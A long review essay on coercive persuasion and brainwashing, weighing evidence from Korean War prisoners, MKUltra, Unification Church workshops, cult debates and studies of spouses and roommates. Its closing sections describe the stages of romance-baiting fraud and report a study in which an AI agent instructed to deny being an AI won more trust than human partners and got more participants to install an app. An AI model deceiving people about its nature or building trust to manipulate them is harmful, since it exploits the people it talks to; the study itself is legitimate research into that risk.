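- Loading the language: using stock phrases that bring thinking to a halt.
- Doctrine over person: putting the doctrine first whenever someone's own experience contradicts it.
- The dispensing of existence: deciding who has a right to exist and who doesn't.

Lifton meant the themes to apply beyond China, and scholars still dispute how well they fit religious groups. None of the eight is defined by how long it lasts. A group could in principle show most of them without confining anyone, although confinement makes milieu control much easier.

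### How many prisoners changed

The best-known figure is the 21 Americans who refused to go home, roughly one in 200 of the about 4,400 American prisoners who survived the war. Allen Dulles, then head of the CIA, declared that the Communists had converted these men against their will. Hinkle and Wolff found that few of them had any real interest in communism. Most had a reputation among other prisoners as informers or collaborators and expected charges at home, while the Chinese promised them education and a better living. Some returned to America when China disappointed them. The number who refused to go home is therefore a bad measure of conversion, and it would also leave out any sincere convert who went home and kept quiet.

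Estimates of how many prisoners collaborated depend on what counts as collaboration. Schein, quoted by Global Dashboard, says that only a few men avoided it altogether, because most at some point did something that seemed trivial to them but that the Chinese could use. The numbers for confessions are better. Hinkle and Wolff count 78 airmen whom interrogators in North Korea pressed to admit to war crimes, mainly germ warfare; 38 confessed and 40 did not.

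Biderman distrusted even that division. His scale of responses runs from refusing to talk, through writing a confession but refusing to sign it, to sincerely accepting guilt. Almost every man mixed resistance with compliance, and nobody sincerely accepted guilt. Only a few airmen received the full treatment, and the Chinese could not make any of them behave entirely like the "repentant criminal" they wanted. The airmen's confessions therefore look like compliance.

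Some of the civilians changed their beliefs, but the totals are much vaguer. Schein reports that almost all of the imprisoned American civilians had allegedly confessed and that "a small percentage" seemed converted when they were released. He and his colleagues interviewed 15 people three to five years after their release, choosing those who had experienced the full force of thought reform, whether or not it had worked.

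Other writers often get Lifton's sample wrong. The Art and Popular Culture Encyclopedia, for example, says that he interviewed 25 Americans. His book lists 15 Chinese and 25 Westerners, including seven Germans, seven French and only five Americans. Thirteen of the Westerners were missionaries. He had met American prisoners of war earlier, in Korea and on a ship home, but they aren't part of this sample.

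Lifton saw many of the Westerners within days of their release and typically talked to each for 15 to 20 hours. One was a French doctor he calls Charles Vincent, who had spent three and a half years in prison. Five days after crossing the border, Vincent asked whether Lifton stood on "the people's side" or the imperialists'. Lifton grouped the Westerners by their responses as obviously confused, apparent converts or apparent resisters. When he visited many of them three or four years later, they had begun to reconstruct their memories of prison. Conversion wasn't always brief or imaginary, though, and he gives a chapter to a priest he calls "the converted Jesuit".

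His Chinese subjects tell us even less about how often thought reform succeeded, because they come disproportionately from its failures. Most had left China, often because they had reacted badly to thought reform, and people who had been won over had less reason to leave. Their accounts are still useful for understanding what the process felt like.

The selection bias is in the opposite direction for the people whom newspapers called "brainwashed". Hinkle and Wolff found that, before their arrest, these people had rebelled against their parents' way of life and had few ties at home. They spoke fluent Chinese, and most had sympathised with socialism for years. They had turned down a chance to leave after the revolution, mostly because they liked it and wanted to see how it turned out. In prison they committed themselves to ideas they had already found attractive. They stayed openly pro-Communist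 for up to several months after release, and then most returned to something like their earlier sympathy.

Schein, by contrast, thought that the change in his few cases had lasted. He and Hinkle and Wolff may have studied different cases or defined "lasting" differently. Nobody had measured the prisoners' beliefs before their arrest, so the researchers had to reconstruct those beliefs afterwards, partly from the memories of people who had spent years rewriting their life stories for an interrogator.

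| Group | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American prisoners of war who survived | Refused to go home | 21 of about 4,400 |
| Airmen pressed to admit to war crimes in North Korea | Confessed | 38 of 78 |
| Airmen who got the full confession treatment | Behaved entirely as repentant criminals | None of "a few" |
| American civilians in Chinese prisons | Seemed converted on release | "A small percentage" |

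### Lectures and small groups

Persuasion seems to have worked less well in camp-wide lectures than in prison cells. Schein found little ideological change among the prisoners of war, and he and others then studied the civilians because some of the civilians seemed to have changed sincerely. The Soviet Union had earlier used lectures and discussion groups on German prisoners of war. Hinkle and Wolff estimate that about 10 percent of those prisoners developed some sympathy for communism, and point out that Germany had a large Communist party before Hitler, so some of these men may have needed little persuading.

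But the camps and the prisons differed in many ways. The civilians often served longer and had less privacy, and many of them had chosen to live in China. In the camps, the lecturers were often "absurdly ignorant" of American conditions, in Hinkle and Wolff's words, and the captors kept thinner files on each man. Small groups might explain the difference in results, but so might better teachers, more time or a friendlier audience. Nobody assigned prisoners to treatments at random, and researchers can't calculate a conversion rate because they don't know how many civilians went through each kind of cell.

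Comparisons within the prisons come a little closer to testing the effect of time. Hinkle and Wolff found no direct relation between how long a prisoner spent in a group cell and how far he had adopted Communist views. This is only weak evidence against the idea that longer contact makes persuasion more effective, because the Chinese kept people in these cells until they seemed reformed. The most resistant prisoners therefore stayed longest, which would hide any effect of the extra time.

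Long contact could also be a sign of inefficient interrogation. Interrogators tried for two full years to get a confession from one airman, and Biderman thought such delays came partly from the interrogators' refusal to say what they wanted. The prisoner had to guess his own crimes, then invent details that matched what other prisoners had invented. North Korean interrogators got some false confessions more quickly than the Chinese did, and Biderman thought asking outright was easier. The Chinese interrogators' success tripled as they gained experience, so skill seems to have mattered a good deal.

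The airmen's experience also makes it hard to conclude that individual attention simply works better than lectures. They faced long, personal interrogations by people who controlled their food and sleep. About half of those in Hinkle and Wolff's count confessed, but Biderman found nobody who sincerely adopted the captors' views. The interrogators wanted confessions more than converts, so this isn't a fair test of whether they could have changed the airmen's beliefs. If anything in the Chinese system did change beliefs, my best guess is that it was living among people who already seemed to hold the captors' views.

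### Patty Hearst

Coercive persuasion may not require years of captivity. In February 1974 a small left-wing group, the Symbionese Liberation Army, kidnapped Patricia Hearst, a 19-year-old newspaper heiress. The group kept her blindfolded in a closet for weeks, abused her and lectured her on politics. About two months after the kidnapping she announced on tape that she had joined them, and soon afterwards a security camera filmed her helping them rob a bank.

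At Hearst's trial in 1976, four experts, including Lifton, testified for the defence that the group had treated her as the Communists had treated prisoners in the Korean War, but the jury convicted her. The historian of science Rebecca Lemov discusses the case in *Brainwashing?*, a Harvard Gazette interview about her book *The Instability of Truth* (2025). She quotes Hearst as saying, "I accommodated my thoughts to coincide with theirs." Lemov thinks Hearst couldn't just pretend to be a soldier for the group and had to become one.

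Fear alone could explain the robbery. It is a less obvious explanation for what Hearst did a month later, when she was alone in a van and fired a gun to help two members of the group escape from a shop. She stayed with its survivors until her arrest in September 1975, and gave up the group's views after she was separated from them. That pattern looks like identification with her captors, although someone who expected them to find and kill her might have behaved the same way.

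Two months is a short time, but it contains about 1,400 hours, and her captors controlled nearly all of them. Friends who met for three hours a week would need about nine years to spend that long together. The case therefore suggests that near-total control can speed up persuasion, but it is much weaker evidence about whether ordinary contact could do the same. It also doesn't provide a success rate, because kidnap victims don't get public attention for not joining their captors.

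### MKUltra

The CIA looked for a faster method. Its secret MKUltra programme began in 1953, during the alarm over the Korean War prisoners, and paid for research on LSD and other drugs, hypnosis, electroshock and isolation. Some subjects did not know they were taking part.

Ewen Cameron, a Montreal psychiatrist who received some of the money, used methods close to the popular picture of emptying a mind and refilling it. He kept patients asleep for long periods with drugs, gave them intensive electroshock, and played them recorded messages over and over. Many patients lost memories, but he never found a reliable way to give them new attitudes. These results fit Barnes's contrast between damaging a mind and instilling a chosen belief.

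Bob and Gretchen Passantino wrote in a 1994 article, quoted in *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, that the CIA's experiments failed to produce "even one potential Manchurian Candidate", meaning a person programmed to kill. The Passantinos were arguing against mind-control theories, and nobody can check every experiment because the CIA destroyed many of the programme's files in 1973. But no reliable method has become known since.

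Cameron controlled his patients and could repeat a taped message as often as he liked, but patients couldn't get answers to their objections from a tape, and they had no new group to join. The Chinese cells had cruder equipment but far more conversation. The comparison is rough, since Cameron's patients were ill and his treatment impaired their ability to learn, but it is at least consistent with Schein's claim that the prisoners were really persuaded as well as coerced.

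The CIA also had links to the prison research. In his preface, Schein thanks James Monroe of the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, which the agency used to fund MKUltra work. Harold Wolff helped to found the society. These links are a reason for caution about the studies, but they don't obviously explain why Schein and Wolff both reported that the Chinese had no secret technique, since the agency was hoping for a powerful one.

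### Whether brainwashing is a myth

*Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, an online collection of excerpts and commentary, says that brainwashing as most people understand it doesn't exist or has almost no effect. Most of its evidence concerns religious groups, but it also reports that in 1959 Schein judged the Chinese programme a relative failure, "considering the effort devoted to it". Twenty-one refusals and a handful of converts do seem a small result for years of lectures, interrogations and cell meetings.

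Lemov thinks it is a mistake to dismiss the idea of brainwashing, which she describes as coercion combined with persuasion. She says it works on emotions more than on ideas, often by exploiting guilt or old trauma. The psychiatrist Joel Dimsdale also takes coercive persuasion seriously in *Dark Persuasion* (2021), a history that runs from Pavlov to social media. The prison studies support Lemov's emphasis on guilt, which Schein gave its own chapter. The Air Force also found no link between education and resistance, which lends some support to her warning that intelligence is no defence.

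Lemov goes too far when she says there is no protection against brainwashing. Forty of the 78 airmen never confessed, and Hinkle and Wolff thought resistance depended on personal values, character and circumstances. She also extends the idea to social media and AI companions, which can target people individually. Those systems may have the personal information that an interrogator had, but they can't stop their users from talking to other people.

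This dispute is partly about how to define brainwashing. If it has to be permanent, these studies contain very few possible cases and no proven method. Hinkle and Wolff's evidence better supports their more limited claim that the Chinese prison procedure always had some effect but was "never more than partly effective".

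## Recruitment to religious groups without confinement

In the 1970s, new religious groups recruited thousands of young people in North America and Western Europe, and many of their parents thought brainwashing was the only possible explanation. Like prisoners in the Chinese cells, recruits to some of these groups spent long days learning a doctrine among people who already believed it, but members could usually leave. Researchers could also count the people who heard the message and went home, so they could calculate a conversion rate, which is missing for the prisons.

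Much of the argument was about the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954. Its members, whom outsiders called "Moonies", believed that Moon was the Messiah. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Unification Church*, Western converts of the time typically lived in a church centre and worked for the movement full time, raising money or recruiting. Many later married someone Moon had picked for them, whom they might never have met.

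### The workshop figures

The church recruited through residential workshops. People who accepted an invitation came for a couple of days, and the church then encouraged them to stay for longer courses.

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, spent about two years negotiating access to the Unification Church in Britain. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) recalls insisting on independent funding and a complete membership list from which she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in the church's centres and gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups. According to Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church*, Barker's surveys covered 224 British members, 217 people at workshops and 1,621 people who had applied to attend one.

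She then followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a workshop in the London area in 1979, a study she describes in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). Ninety percent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. In *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of the book, Sexton (1984) reports that 10 percent joined for more than a week and 4 percent were full-time members two years later. Another summary of the book gives these figures as 8 percent and just under 4 percent.

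The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 people through a 21-day sequence of workshops in the United States. He found that 71 percent left after the first two days and 9 percent eventually joined (*Psychological induction into the large-group*, 1980).

| Step | Barker, London | Galanter, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a first workshop | Over 1,000 | 104 |
| Stayed for a longer workshop | | About 30 (29%) |
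| Joined | 80 to 100 per 1,000 (8–10%) | About 9 (9%, or three in ten of those who stayed on) |
| Full-time members two years later | About 40 per 1,000 (4%, or 40–50% of joiners) | |

The two studies agree closely on the share who joined. A summary by the economist Laurence Iannaccone, quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*, says that fewer than 25 percent of those who went to a two-day retreat joined for more than a week. That is consistent with a joining rate of 10 percent, but 25 percent would be an oddly high limit to give for it, so he may have counted people who only stayed on for another course. He also reports that fewer than one in 200 of all visitors to a church centre were still members two years later. If 4 percent of workshop guests were still members by then, fewer than one in eight visitors can have gone on to a workshop, so people had been selecting themselves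 for some time before Barker started counting.

Critics of the church thought that 4 percent was a remarkable success. They pointed out that only about 1 percent of the audience came forward at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, and that those people then went back to their families and jobs. The comparison is skewed in the workshops' favor, because workshop guests had already agreed to spend days with the group, while people at a rally had come only for an evening. But the critics were right that the size of the change matters. Deep canvassing shifts attitudes slightly, whereas the workshops left most guests unchanged but led one in 25 to give up a career for the church and still be there two years later.

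Galanter also gave his participants psychological tests at several points. The people who stayed after the first two days felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. The workshop may have persuaded them, or they may have arrived more sympathetic. Those who stayed on but eventually dropped out felt as close to the group as the joiners did and accepted the church's beliefs as much, but they had stronger personal ties outside the group.

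About 20 people seem to have been as convinced as the converts but went home anyway. With only about nine joiners, the tests could easily have missed a moderate difference in belief. But if the result is right, persuading someone of the doctrine wasn't enough to recruit them, and it also mattered whether they had friends and family elsewhere, which the workshop couldn't change.

### Inside a workshop

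The freedom to leave was not always complete. One man who attended a week-long workshop at Barrytown, New York, wrote that when he insisted on going home, members promised to call a taxi for him but didn't. He called one himself, and his backpack disappeared. He got away after threatening to sue.

The church's camps in northern California had the strongest reputation for manipulation. Recruiters there often hid which group they belonged to, and leaders discouraged conversation that strayed from the day's themes. Each discussion group included enough church members to steer it, and they could cut off a guest's doubts before anyone else heard them. Barker (2018) recalls in *The Unification Church* that the staff at Camp K, where she did some of her research, asked guests for their dreams before breakfast and told them what the dreams really meant. Her London figures may not apply to California,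 where critics thought the church recruited more effectively.

Galanti, an anthropologist, went to Camp K under an assumed identity, expecting to see brainwashing. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984), she reports that she didn't find the techniques she expected, but that the members still influenced her through subtle and powerful socialisation. She stayed only three days, and her account is one person's impression.

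### Lofland and Stark's model

The best-known theory of how such conversions happen comes from an earlier study of the same church. John Lofland observed the small group that its missionary Young Oon Kim had set up on the American West Coast. In 1965 he and Rodney Stark published "Becoming a World-Saver", which proposed seven conditions that together lead someone to convert.

Three of the conditions concern what the person is like beforehand. They have felt serious tension for a long time, they tend to look for religious solutions to problems, and they see themselves as a religious seeker. The other four concern the encounter. The person meets the group at a turning point, such as losing a job or finishing college, and forms an emotional bond with at least one member. Their ties to people outside the group are weak, or those people are too far away to object. They also interact intensively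 with members, day after day.

Lofland and Stark thought that someone could become a "verbal convert" without the last condition, intensive interaction with members. Verbal converts profess the belief, and members may accept them as sincere, but they do little about it. Intensive interaction produces "total converts", who put their lives at the group's disposal. In this account, the bond with members makes the belief plausible, and the time spent with them leads the convert to act on it.

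Lofland revised the account in 1978. The original model made the convert seem rather passive, and the church had also changed; he wrote that it had once gained converts almost by accident but had begun recruiting systematically around 1972. He described a sequence in which members make contact with someone, draw them in with an invitation, occupy their full attention at a workshop, surround them with affection and then ask for commitment.

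Later tests supported some of the seven conditions better than others. David Snow and Cynthia Phillips (1980) compared the model with conversions to the Buddhist movement Nichiren Shoshu in America. They found good support for bonds with members and for intensive interaction, but doubted most of the rest. Converts often described a crisis or turning point before they joined, but people learn to retell their past in a new group's terms. Weak outside ties weren't necessary, since members generally kept their homes and jobs and recruited through the friends and relatives they already had. Outside ties may therefore be an obstacle mainly for groups that want people to move in.

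Stark and William Bainbridge (1980) reported that Mormon missionaries who knocked on strangers' doors converted about one household in 1,000. When the missionaries met someone at the home of a Mormon friend or relative, about half converted. This 500-fold difference may overstate the effect of personal bonds, because people who agree to meet missionaries at a friend's home know the purpose of the meeting, and friends presumably don't invite people who would hate it. The friendship may have persuaded the converts over several years, or it may have helped the church find people who were already close to joining.

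Other researchers think that accounts based on friendship underrate the doctrine. Barker argues that the church's religious teaching attracted a considerable number of recruits and may have played a significant part for most of them. Many were looking for something they couldn't easily discuss elsewhere. If so, a workshop worked partly because enough people heard the teaching to include the few who wanted it.

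### The dispute over cults and brainwashing

In November 1978 more than 900 members of the People's Temple, an American group led by Jim Jones, died at Jonestown, its settlement in the jungle of Guyana. Most drank cyanide. The deaths made the brainwashing explanation far more popular, and journalists began to treat very different groups as a single "cult" problem (Barker, 1986, *Religious Movements*). But Jonestown is a poor example of what groups can do to people who are free to leave, because it was remote, nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, and several people were shot as they tried to escape.

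The psychologist Margaret Singer was the most prominent supporter of the brainwashing explanation. Her *The Process of Brainwashing, Psychological Coercion, and Thought Reform* compares thought reform to a con game, in which a set of interlocking factors changes someone's attitudes quickly or slowly. On her account, the group keeps the person unaware of what it is doing and controls their time and surroundings. It makes them feel powerless, rewards the new behaviour and punishes the old. It also presents a closed system in which any criticism is taken to show a fault in the critic. In her view, none of this requires confinement or an unusually weak target.

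The sociologist James Richardson thought this explanation appealed to people because it let them avoid the idea that young adults had chosen these groups. In *A critique of brainwashing claims*, he describes his opponents as believing in a powerful "psychotechnology" that Soviet and Chinese communists had developed and cults had taken over. But in their study of prisoners, Hinkle and Wolff found no such technology in China. *Psychedelics as Tools for Belief Transmission*, a paper on the ritual use of hallucinogens, makes a related criticism. It traces Singer's theory to behaviourism, which explains behaviour by conditioning, although she presented the theory as an application of Lifton and Schein.

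Much of the evidence for brainwashing came from former members, and the way they had left seems to have affected what they said. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced the group. Barker's review cites several studies in which deprogrammed members were considerably more hostile to their old group than members who had left on their own. In one of these studies, the sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 voluntary leavers from three groups, and 91 percent said they had taken part entirely voluntarily.

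Deprogrammers may have taught their captives to describe the past as brainwashing. Or parents may have hired deprogrammers mainly when a group had an especially strong hold on someone, in which case the captives already differed from voluntary leavers before the kidnapping. Singer's theory is that people don't notice the manipulation, so a voluntary leaver who noticed none doesn't refute it.

Deprogramming was itself coercive persuasion, and it didn't reliably work. Barker reports that many people kidnapped for deprogramming went back to their movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents, though she doesn't say what proportion did.

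In the 1980s Singer chaired an American Psychological Association (APA) task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control, or DIMPAC. Its report argued that cults and some commercial self-improvement courses used such methods and caused serious harm. In May 1987 the APA board responsible for the report rejected it for lacking scientific rigour and even-handedness, and warned task force members not to imply that the APA supported their views.

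The board judged that the report had failed to make its case, but said it didn't have enough information to take a position on brainwashing. Singer's opponents often overstate this as an official finding that brainwashing doesn't happen. The decision did Singer a lot of damage. In 1990 a federal court in California refused to hear her evidence in a criminal case, partly because her theory wasn't generally accepted among scientists. She and the sociologist Richard Ofshe unsuccessfully sued the APA and several scholars, alleging a conspiracy to discredit them.

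The court cases explain some of the bitterness. Former members were suing religious groups for damages, and Singer testified as an expert witness. The psychologist Dick Anthony and the sociologist Thomas Robbins argued that her testimony created an exception to the constitutional protection of religion, because it let juries treat an unpopular faith as evidence of an injury. Even if they were right about the law, that would not settle whether the workshops changed anyone's mind.

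### The cost of leaving

Barker's main argument against brainwashing is that nine out of ten guests declined to join and most converts soon left, so the church's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. This is a strong reply to parents who had heard that their children could never escape. It is weaker against the claim that the techniques work on a minority, as a drug can help some patients but not others.

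In "Exit Cost Analysis" (1998), the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued that brainwashing explains little about why people join but helps to explain why some of them stay. In his account, it makes leaving so hard that unhappy members can't bring themselves to go, even when nobody is confining them. He quoted another sociologist, Stephen Kent, who said that groups use it to retain members, not to obtain them. On this view, brainwashing has its effect mostly after the stage that the workshop figures cover.

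A convert who has given up a degree, lives in the church's house and has a spouse chosen by Moon would clearly lose a great deal by leaving. *Grieving the Living*, a study of former Jehovah's Witnesses, documents the harm from shunning, in which family and friends who stay in the faith cut off those who leave. Its interviewees described rejection, isolation and the loss of a group that one called "my tribe".

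Other exit costs exist only in the member's mind, such as the fear that leaving will ruin their soul or the feeling that they would be nobody outside the group. Zablocki's argument for brainwashing depends on these costs, since brainwashing isn't needed to explain why a person stays for the sake of their children. They are hard to measure separately from ordinary belief, because someone who sincerely thinks that leaving means damnation will be reluctant to leave, however they came to think so.

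In a chapter of *Misunderstanding Cults* (2001), Anthony argued that Zablocki's theory kept the old idea of people losing their free will and made it too vague to test. This seems partly unfair, because the theory implies that some members should stay long after they begin to doubt. The sociologist James Beckford found something like that among people who had left the Unification Church. Most described long-standing doubts they had tried to suppress, and then a sudden decision to leave, set off by a chance conversation or a bout of homesickness. However, people in unhappy marriages and jobs often describe the same thing.

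The high turnover also limits how much the difficulty of leaving can explain. Barker's review estimates that the church never had more than 10,000 full-time members in the West at one time, although 30,000 or more may have passed through in the 1970s. Most converts could leave despite the difficulty, at least in the first couple of years.

### Separating selection from influence

If the workshops mainly selected people, those who joined should have differed from the others before they arrived. Researchers have checked this prediction reasonably well. They have hardly tested whether joining depended on what happened at the workshops, or whether similar people who got less contact joined less often, both of which we would expect if the workshops mainly influenced people.

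The joiners do seem to have differed from people who did not join. Galanter's joiners had weaker ties outside the group. But Barker's review found little sign in psychological tests that converts were abnormally weak or disturbed, although some clinicians disputed the tests. In her own comparison, the people who looked most suggestible tended not to join, or to leave soon afterwards. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* (2026) summarises the current view of joining as an interaction, in which a person in a crisis or a period of change meets a group that offers warmth and a mission, then commits in small steps, from an introductory meeting to a seminar to a residential stay.

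Lists of what makes people vulnerable to recruitment can also describe many people who never join. Barker complains that some of this research could leave a reader wondering why every young adult hasn't joined. One study she mentions gives nine reasons, including seeking a family, adventure or attention and having a dead-end job. These would apply to a large share of the people at any university. Without a comparison group, researchers can't tell whether they are more common among converts than among other people.

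| | If selection explains it | If influence explains it | What researchers have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | People who were already looking or had few ties | People who got more or better contact, whatever they were like before | Joiners differed from other guests; nobody varied the amount of contact at random |
| Who leaves | Those who fitted badly, mostly early on | Those who spend less time with members | Most joiners left within two years; the reasons are unclear |
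| What leavers believe | Roughly what they believed before | The group's beliefs, at least until these fade | Interviews after leaving, but no measurements from before the first contact |

Departures are especially hard to interpret. If leaving gets harder the longer people stay, long-standing members should leave less often than new ones. But the same would happen if leaving got no harder and the least committed members left first, as in Owen's discussion group.

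A fair test of influence would randomly select which of the people who wanted to go on to the 21-day workshop could attend. The closest comparison is with the children of members, who had more contact with the church than any recruit and hadn't chosen that contact. Barker found that a large majority of the first generation born into the movement had left. Even a childhood of contact usually wasn't enough to keep them in the church, though their leaving doesn't show how many of its beliefs they kept.

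## Long contact with partners, friends and fraudsters

Barnes used the spouse as an example of someone with unusual power over a person's opinions, and spouses do tend to agree about politics. *The politics of mate choice*, from The Journalist's Resource, describes a 2011 study of more than 5,000 American couples, who were far more alike in political attitudes than in personality or physical traits. But if Ruth and her husband both oppose the bypass, that doesn't show that either persuaded the other, because they may have held similar views when they met. The researchers attributed part of the couples' agreement to their choice of partner rather than to persuasion during the marriage.

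### Whether spouses grow more alike

Researchers can separate these explanations by surveying the same couples repeatedly. If spouses persuade each other, the distance between their answers should shrink.

Long contact between partners mostly doesn't bring their views closer together. Hammond and Sibley gave 171 couples in New Zealand a yearly questionnaire from 2015 to 2018, covering politics, religion and the environment, among other things. According to PsyPost's *Couples' well-being and sociopolitical attitudes change independently over time* (2022), people's views changed but didn't move closer to their partners'. *Dyadic Dynamic in Generalized Political Attitudes* (2026) reports the same result for two other groups of couples, using measures of conspiracy thinking, authoritarianism and support for social hierarchy. Those partners were already very similar at the first survey. One group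 shrank from 249 couples to 76 between surveys, so its result is weak, but the other kept 263 of its 312.

Medical Xpress (2010) reports that couples who had been married longer were also no more alike on most personality traits. The exception was aggression, perhaps because people respond to an aggressive partner in kind.

PsyPost's *Long-term study shows romantic partners mutually shape political party support* reports that a larger New Zealand study did find influence between partners. The study followed 1,613 couples for up to ten years and asked them each year how strongly they supported six political parties. This finding is compatible with the other results, because people can influence each other without becoming more alike. Suppose Ruth's husband starts to like the Green Party more one year, and his influence raises her support a little the next. If her job or the news then lowers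 her support again, they are no more alike than before. The larger study also had more than nine times as many couples as Hammond and Sibley's, so it could detect smaller effects.

All of these studies could have missed the period when couples influence each other most. Hammond and Sibley's participants were aged 22 to 90, and many had presumably been together for years before the first questionnaire. If partners converge in their first few months, a later survey will show only that they agree. British panel surveys provide tentative evidence of an early effect, since people who start a relationship with a voter become more likely to vote. A better test would start when two people meet and use pairs who hadn't chosen each other.

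### Assigned roommates and friends

Strother, Piston and colleagues (2020), in *College roommates have a modest but significant influence*, surveyed 1,641 first-year students at two American universities. The universities assigned the roommates, taking account of preferences such as smoking and room type. Students rated their politics on a five-point scale from "far left" to "far right" in August, before term, and again about seven months later.

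Ellwood (2021) reports in *College students' political views shift closer to their roommates' views over time* that only 24 percent of students gave a different answer the second time. Among students whose roommate had different politics, more than three-quarters gave the same answer both times, according to Times Higher Education's *US students come round to room-mates' political views* (2020). Of those who changed, more than three-quarters moved towards their roommate's views.

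This effect is small. Out of 100 of these students, 24 would change their answer, 18 towards their roommate and 6 away, for a net movement of 12 students. One step on a five-option question is 25 points on a 0–100 scale. If everyone who changed took a single step, the average student moved 3 points towards their roommate after seven months in the same room.

Even 3 points may be too high. A far-left student can only move right, and any roommate who disagrees with him is already on his right, so some students would move towards their roommates even if they never spoke. Strother and colleagues adjusted for this using each student's first answer and still found an effect. They also used the roommate's answer from August, so an event that changed both students' minds during the year can't explain the result. Roommates probably do influence each other, but only slightly.

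David Nickerson's earlier study (2005) of randomly assigned roommates at a private college found even less. A student's opinions at the start of the year were the best predictor of their opinions at the end. Roommates made a significant difference to only two political questions out of a wide variety of questions, one about President George W. Bush and one about gay people. With enough questions, one or two such results can turn up by chance.

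Algan, Dalvit and colleagues (2025), in *Friendship Networks and Political Opinions*, studied the effects of a single week together. Sciences Po, a French university that specialises in politics, assigned new students alphabetically to groups of about 16. The groups spent the week before term on games and tours of Paris, and then the university dissolved them. About six months later, the political gap between two students from the same group was 0.16 points smaller on a ten-point left–right scale than it would otherwise have been, a reduction of just under 2 points on a 0–100 scale. The average gap was 1.93 points on the ten-point scale.

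Algan and colleagues argue that the week had this effect because it created friendships. Being in the same group made two students 17 percentage points more likely to be friends in March. If friendship explains the whole effect, dividing 0.16 by 0.17 gives the effect of one friendship, which is almost a full point on the scale. Their abstract gives a lower estimate that works out at about 0.6. On a 0–100 scale, these estimates mean that a friendship brought two students 6 to 11 points closer, much more than the roommates moved. But the calculation assumes that group members who didn't become friends had no influence on each other. If they did, the estimate is too high.

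Friendship also had no significant effect on pairs who began far apart. It mainly made friends who already agreed more alike, partly because they joined the same political associations. This is discouraging for Owen, who wants to convert an opponent. But in March the students reported their earlier views from memory, and friends who agreed by then may have wrongly remembered always agreeing.

Roommates may also affect what people do. At Florida State University, 73 percent of students whose randomly assigned roommate voted in the 2016 election voted too, compared with 61 percent of those whose roommate didn't. The roommates had known each other for about three months. Students had lived with their parents for about 18 years, and 73 percent of those whose parents always voted turned out, compared with 64 percent of those whose parents never did.

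The 12-point gap between the roommate groups probably exaggerates the roommates' influence, because students who choose the same kind of accommodation may already be alike. When the researchers adjusted for gender, hall and type of suite, roommates made the same choice about voting only 3 percentage points more often than chance would predict, which was not statistically significant. In the 2018 elections, the difference was 5 points and significant.

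### Romance fraud

Roommates mostly want to get along, and few try to convert each other, whereas fraudsters have a goal from the first message and plan the contact around it.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting, in which a fraudster builds a false romance or friendship online and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job.

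The scam has three stages. Operators first contact large numbers of strangers and look for people worth pursuing. Over the next weeks or months, they become part of the victim's daily life, playing a character who seems caring and successful. Once the victim trusts this character, senior staff take over and introduce the fake investment. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

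A stranger who asked for that much money on the first day would almost always fail. After weeks of attention, the victim has a reason to believe claims about an investment that they can't easily check, and doubting the investment would mean doubting someone they care about. In Kelman's terms, the fraudster turns attractiveness into credibility. The fraudster also uses false evidence, such as an investment site that shows invented profits and often lets victims withdraw small sums at first, which may reassure a cautious person who tests it. The long relationship gets victims to the site, but the false evidence also helps persuade them to keep paying.

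Operators also use the conversations to screen people, dropping anyone who has little money, rarely replies or remains sceptical. The selection problem therefore arises here too, because the persuader gives the longest contact to the people who seemed easiest to persuade.

The interviews don't report what share of the people approached eventually pay. That share is probably very low, because the first stage relies on mass messaging. The success rate among people who reached the last stage would be much higher, but it wouldn't apply to anyone the operators had dropped.

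Still, the syndicates want to make money, and they spend most of their labour on conversation. In one Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on the first two stages. This is indirect evidence that they would earn less from brief contact, although some of that labour goes into sorting targets.

It also fits Barnes's view that human contact time is expensive, though AI is not always cheaper, at least when the alternative is forced labour. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages. But the researchers heard of no operation that had fully automated the trust-building stage. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than running the models.

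### A week with a human or an AI partner

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI system could build trust by itself. They recruited volunteers, mostly through a university, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners for at least 15 minutes each a day for seven days, believing that both were people.

One partner was a person from the university with six hours of training in the scammers' general approach. The other was an AI agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and OpenAI's GPT-4o mainly for tasks such as summarising earlier chats. The researchers told the agent to deny being an AI. The conversations stayed platonic. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers told participants the truth at the end.

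Thirty-two people started the main study and 22 finished it. On average they trusted the AI partner more (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a difference at least this large would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The clearest differences were in emotional trust and feelings of connection. The AI also scored higher on reliability, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

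On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Forty-six percent installed it when the AI asked, and 18 percent when the human asked.

With 22 participants, those percentages represent about ten people and four people. How easily chance could produce that difference depends on how many people agreed to both requests. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 3 percent of the time if all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, and about 18 percent of the time if none of them did. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, so some participants may also have wanted one app more than the other.

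The trust ratings are better evidence, but they compare the AI with fairly inexperienced human partners who did this as part of their regular work, whereas professional scammers have months of practice. Participants also sent the AI 70 to 80 percent of their messages. It may have earned more trust because it was more available, or people may have written to it more because they already liked it. One participant called talking to it "almost addictive". To separate these explanations, researchers would have to limit both partners to the same amount of conversation.

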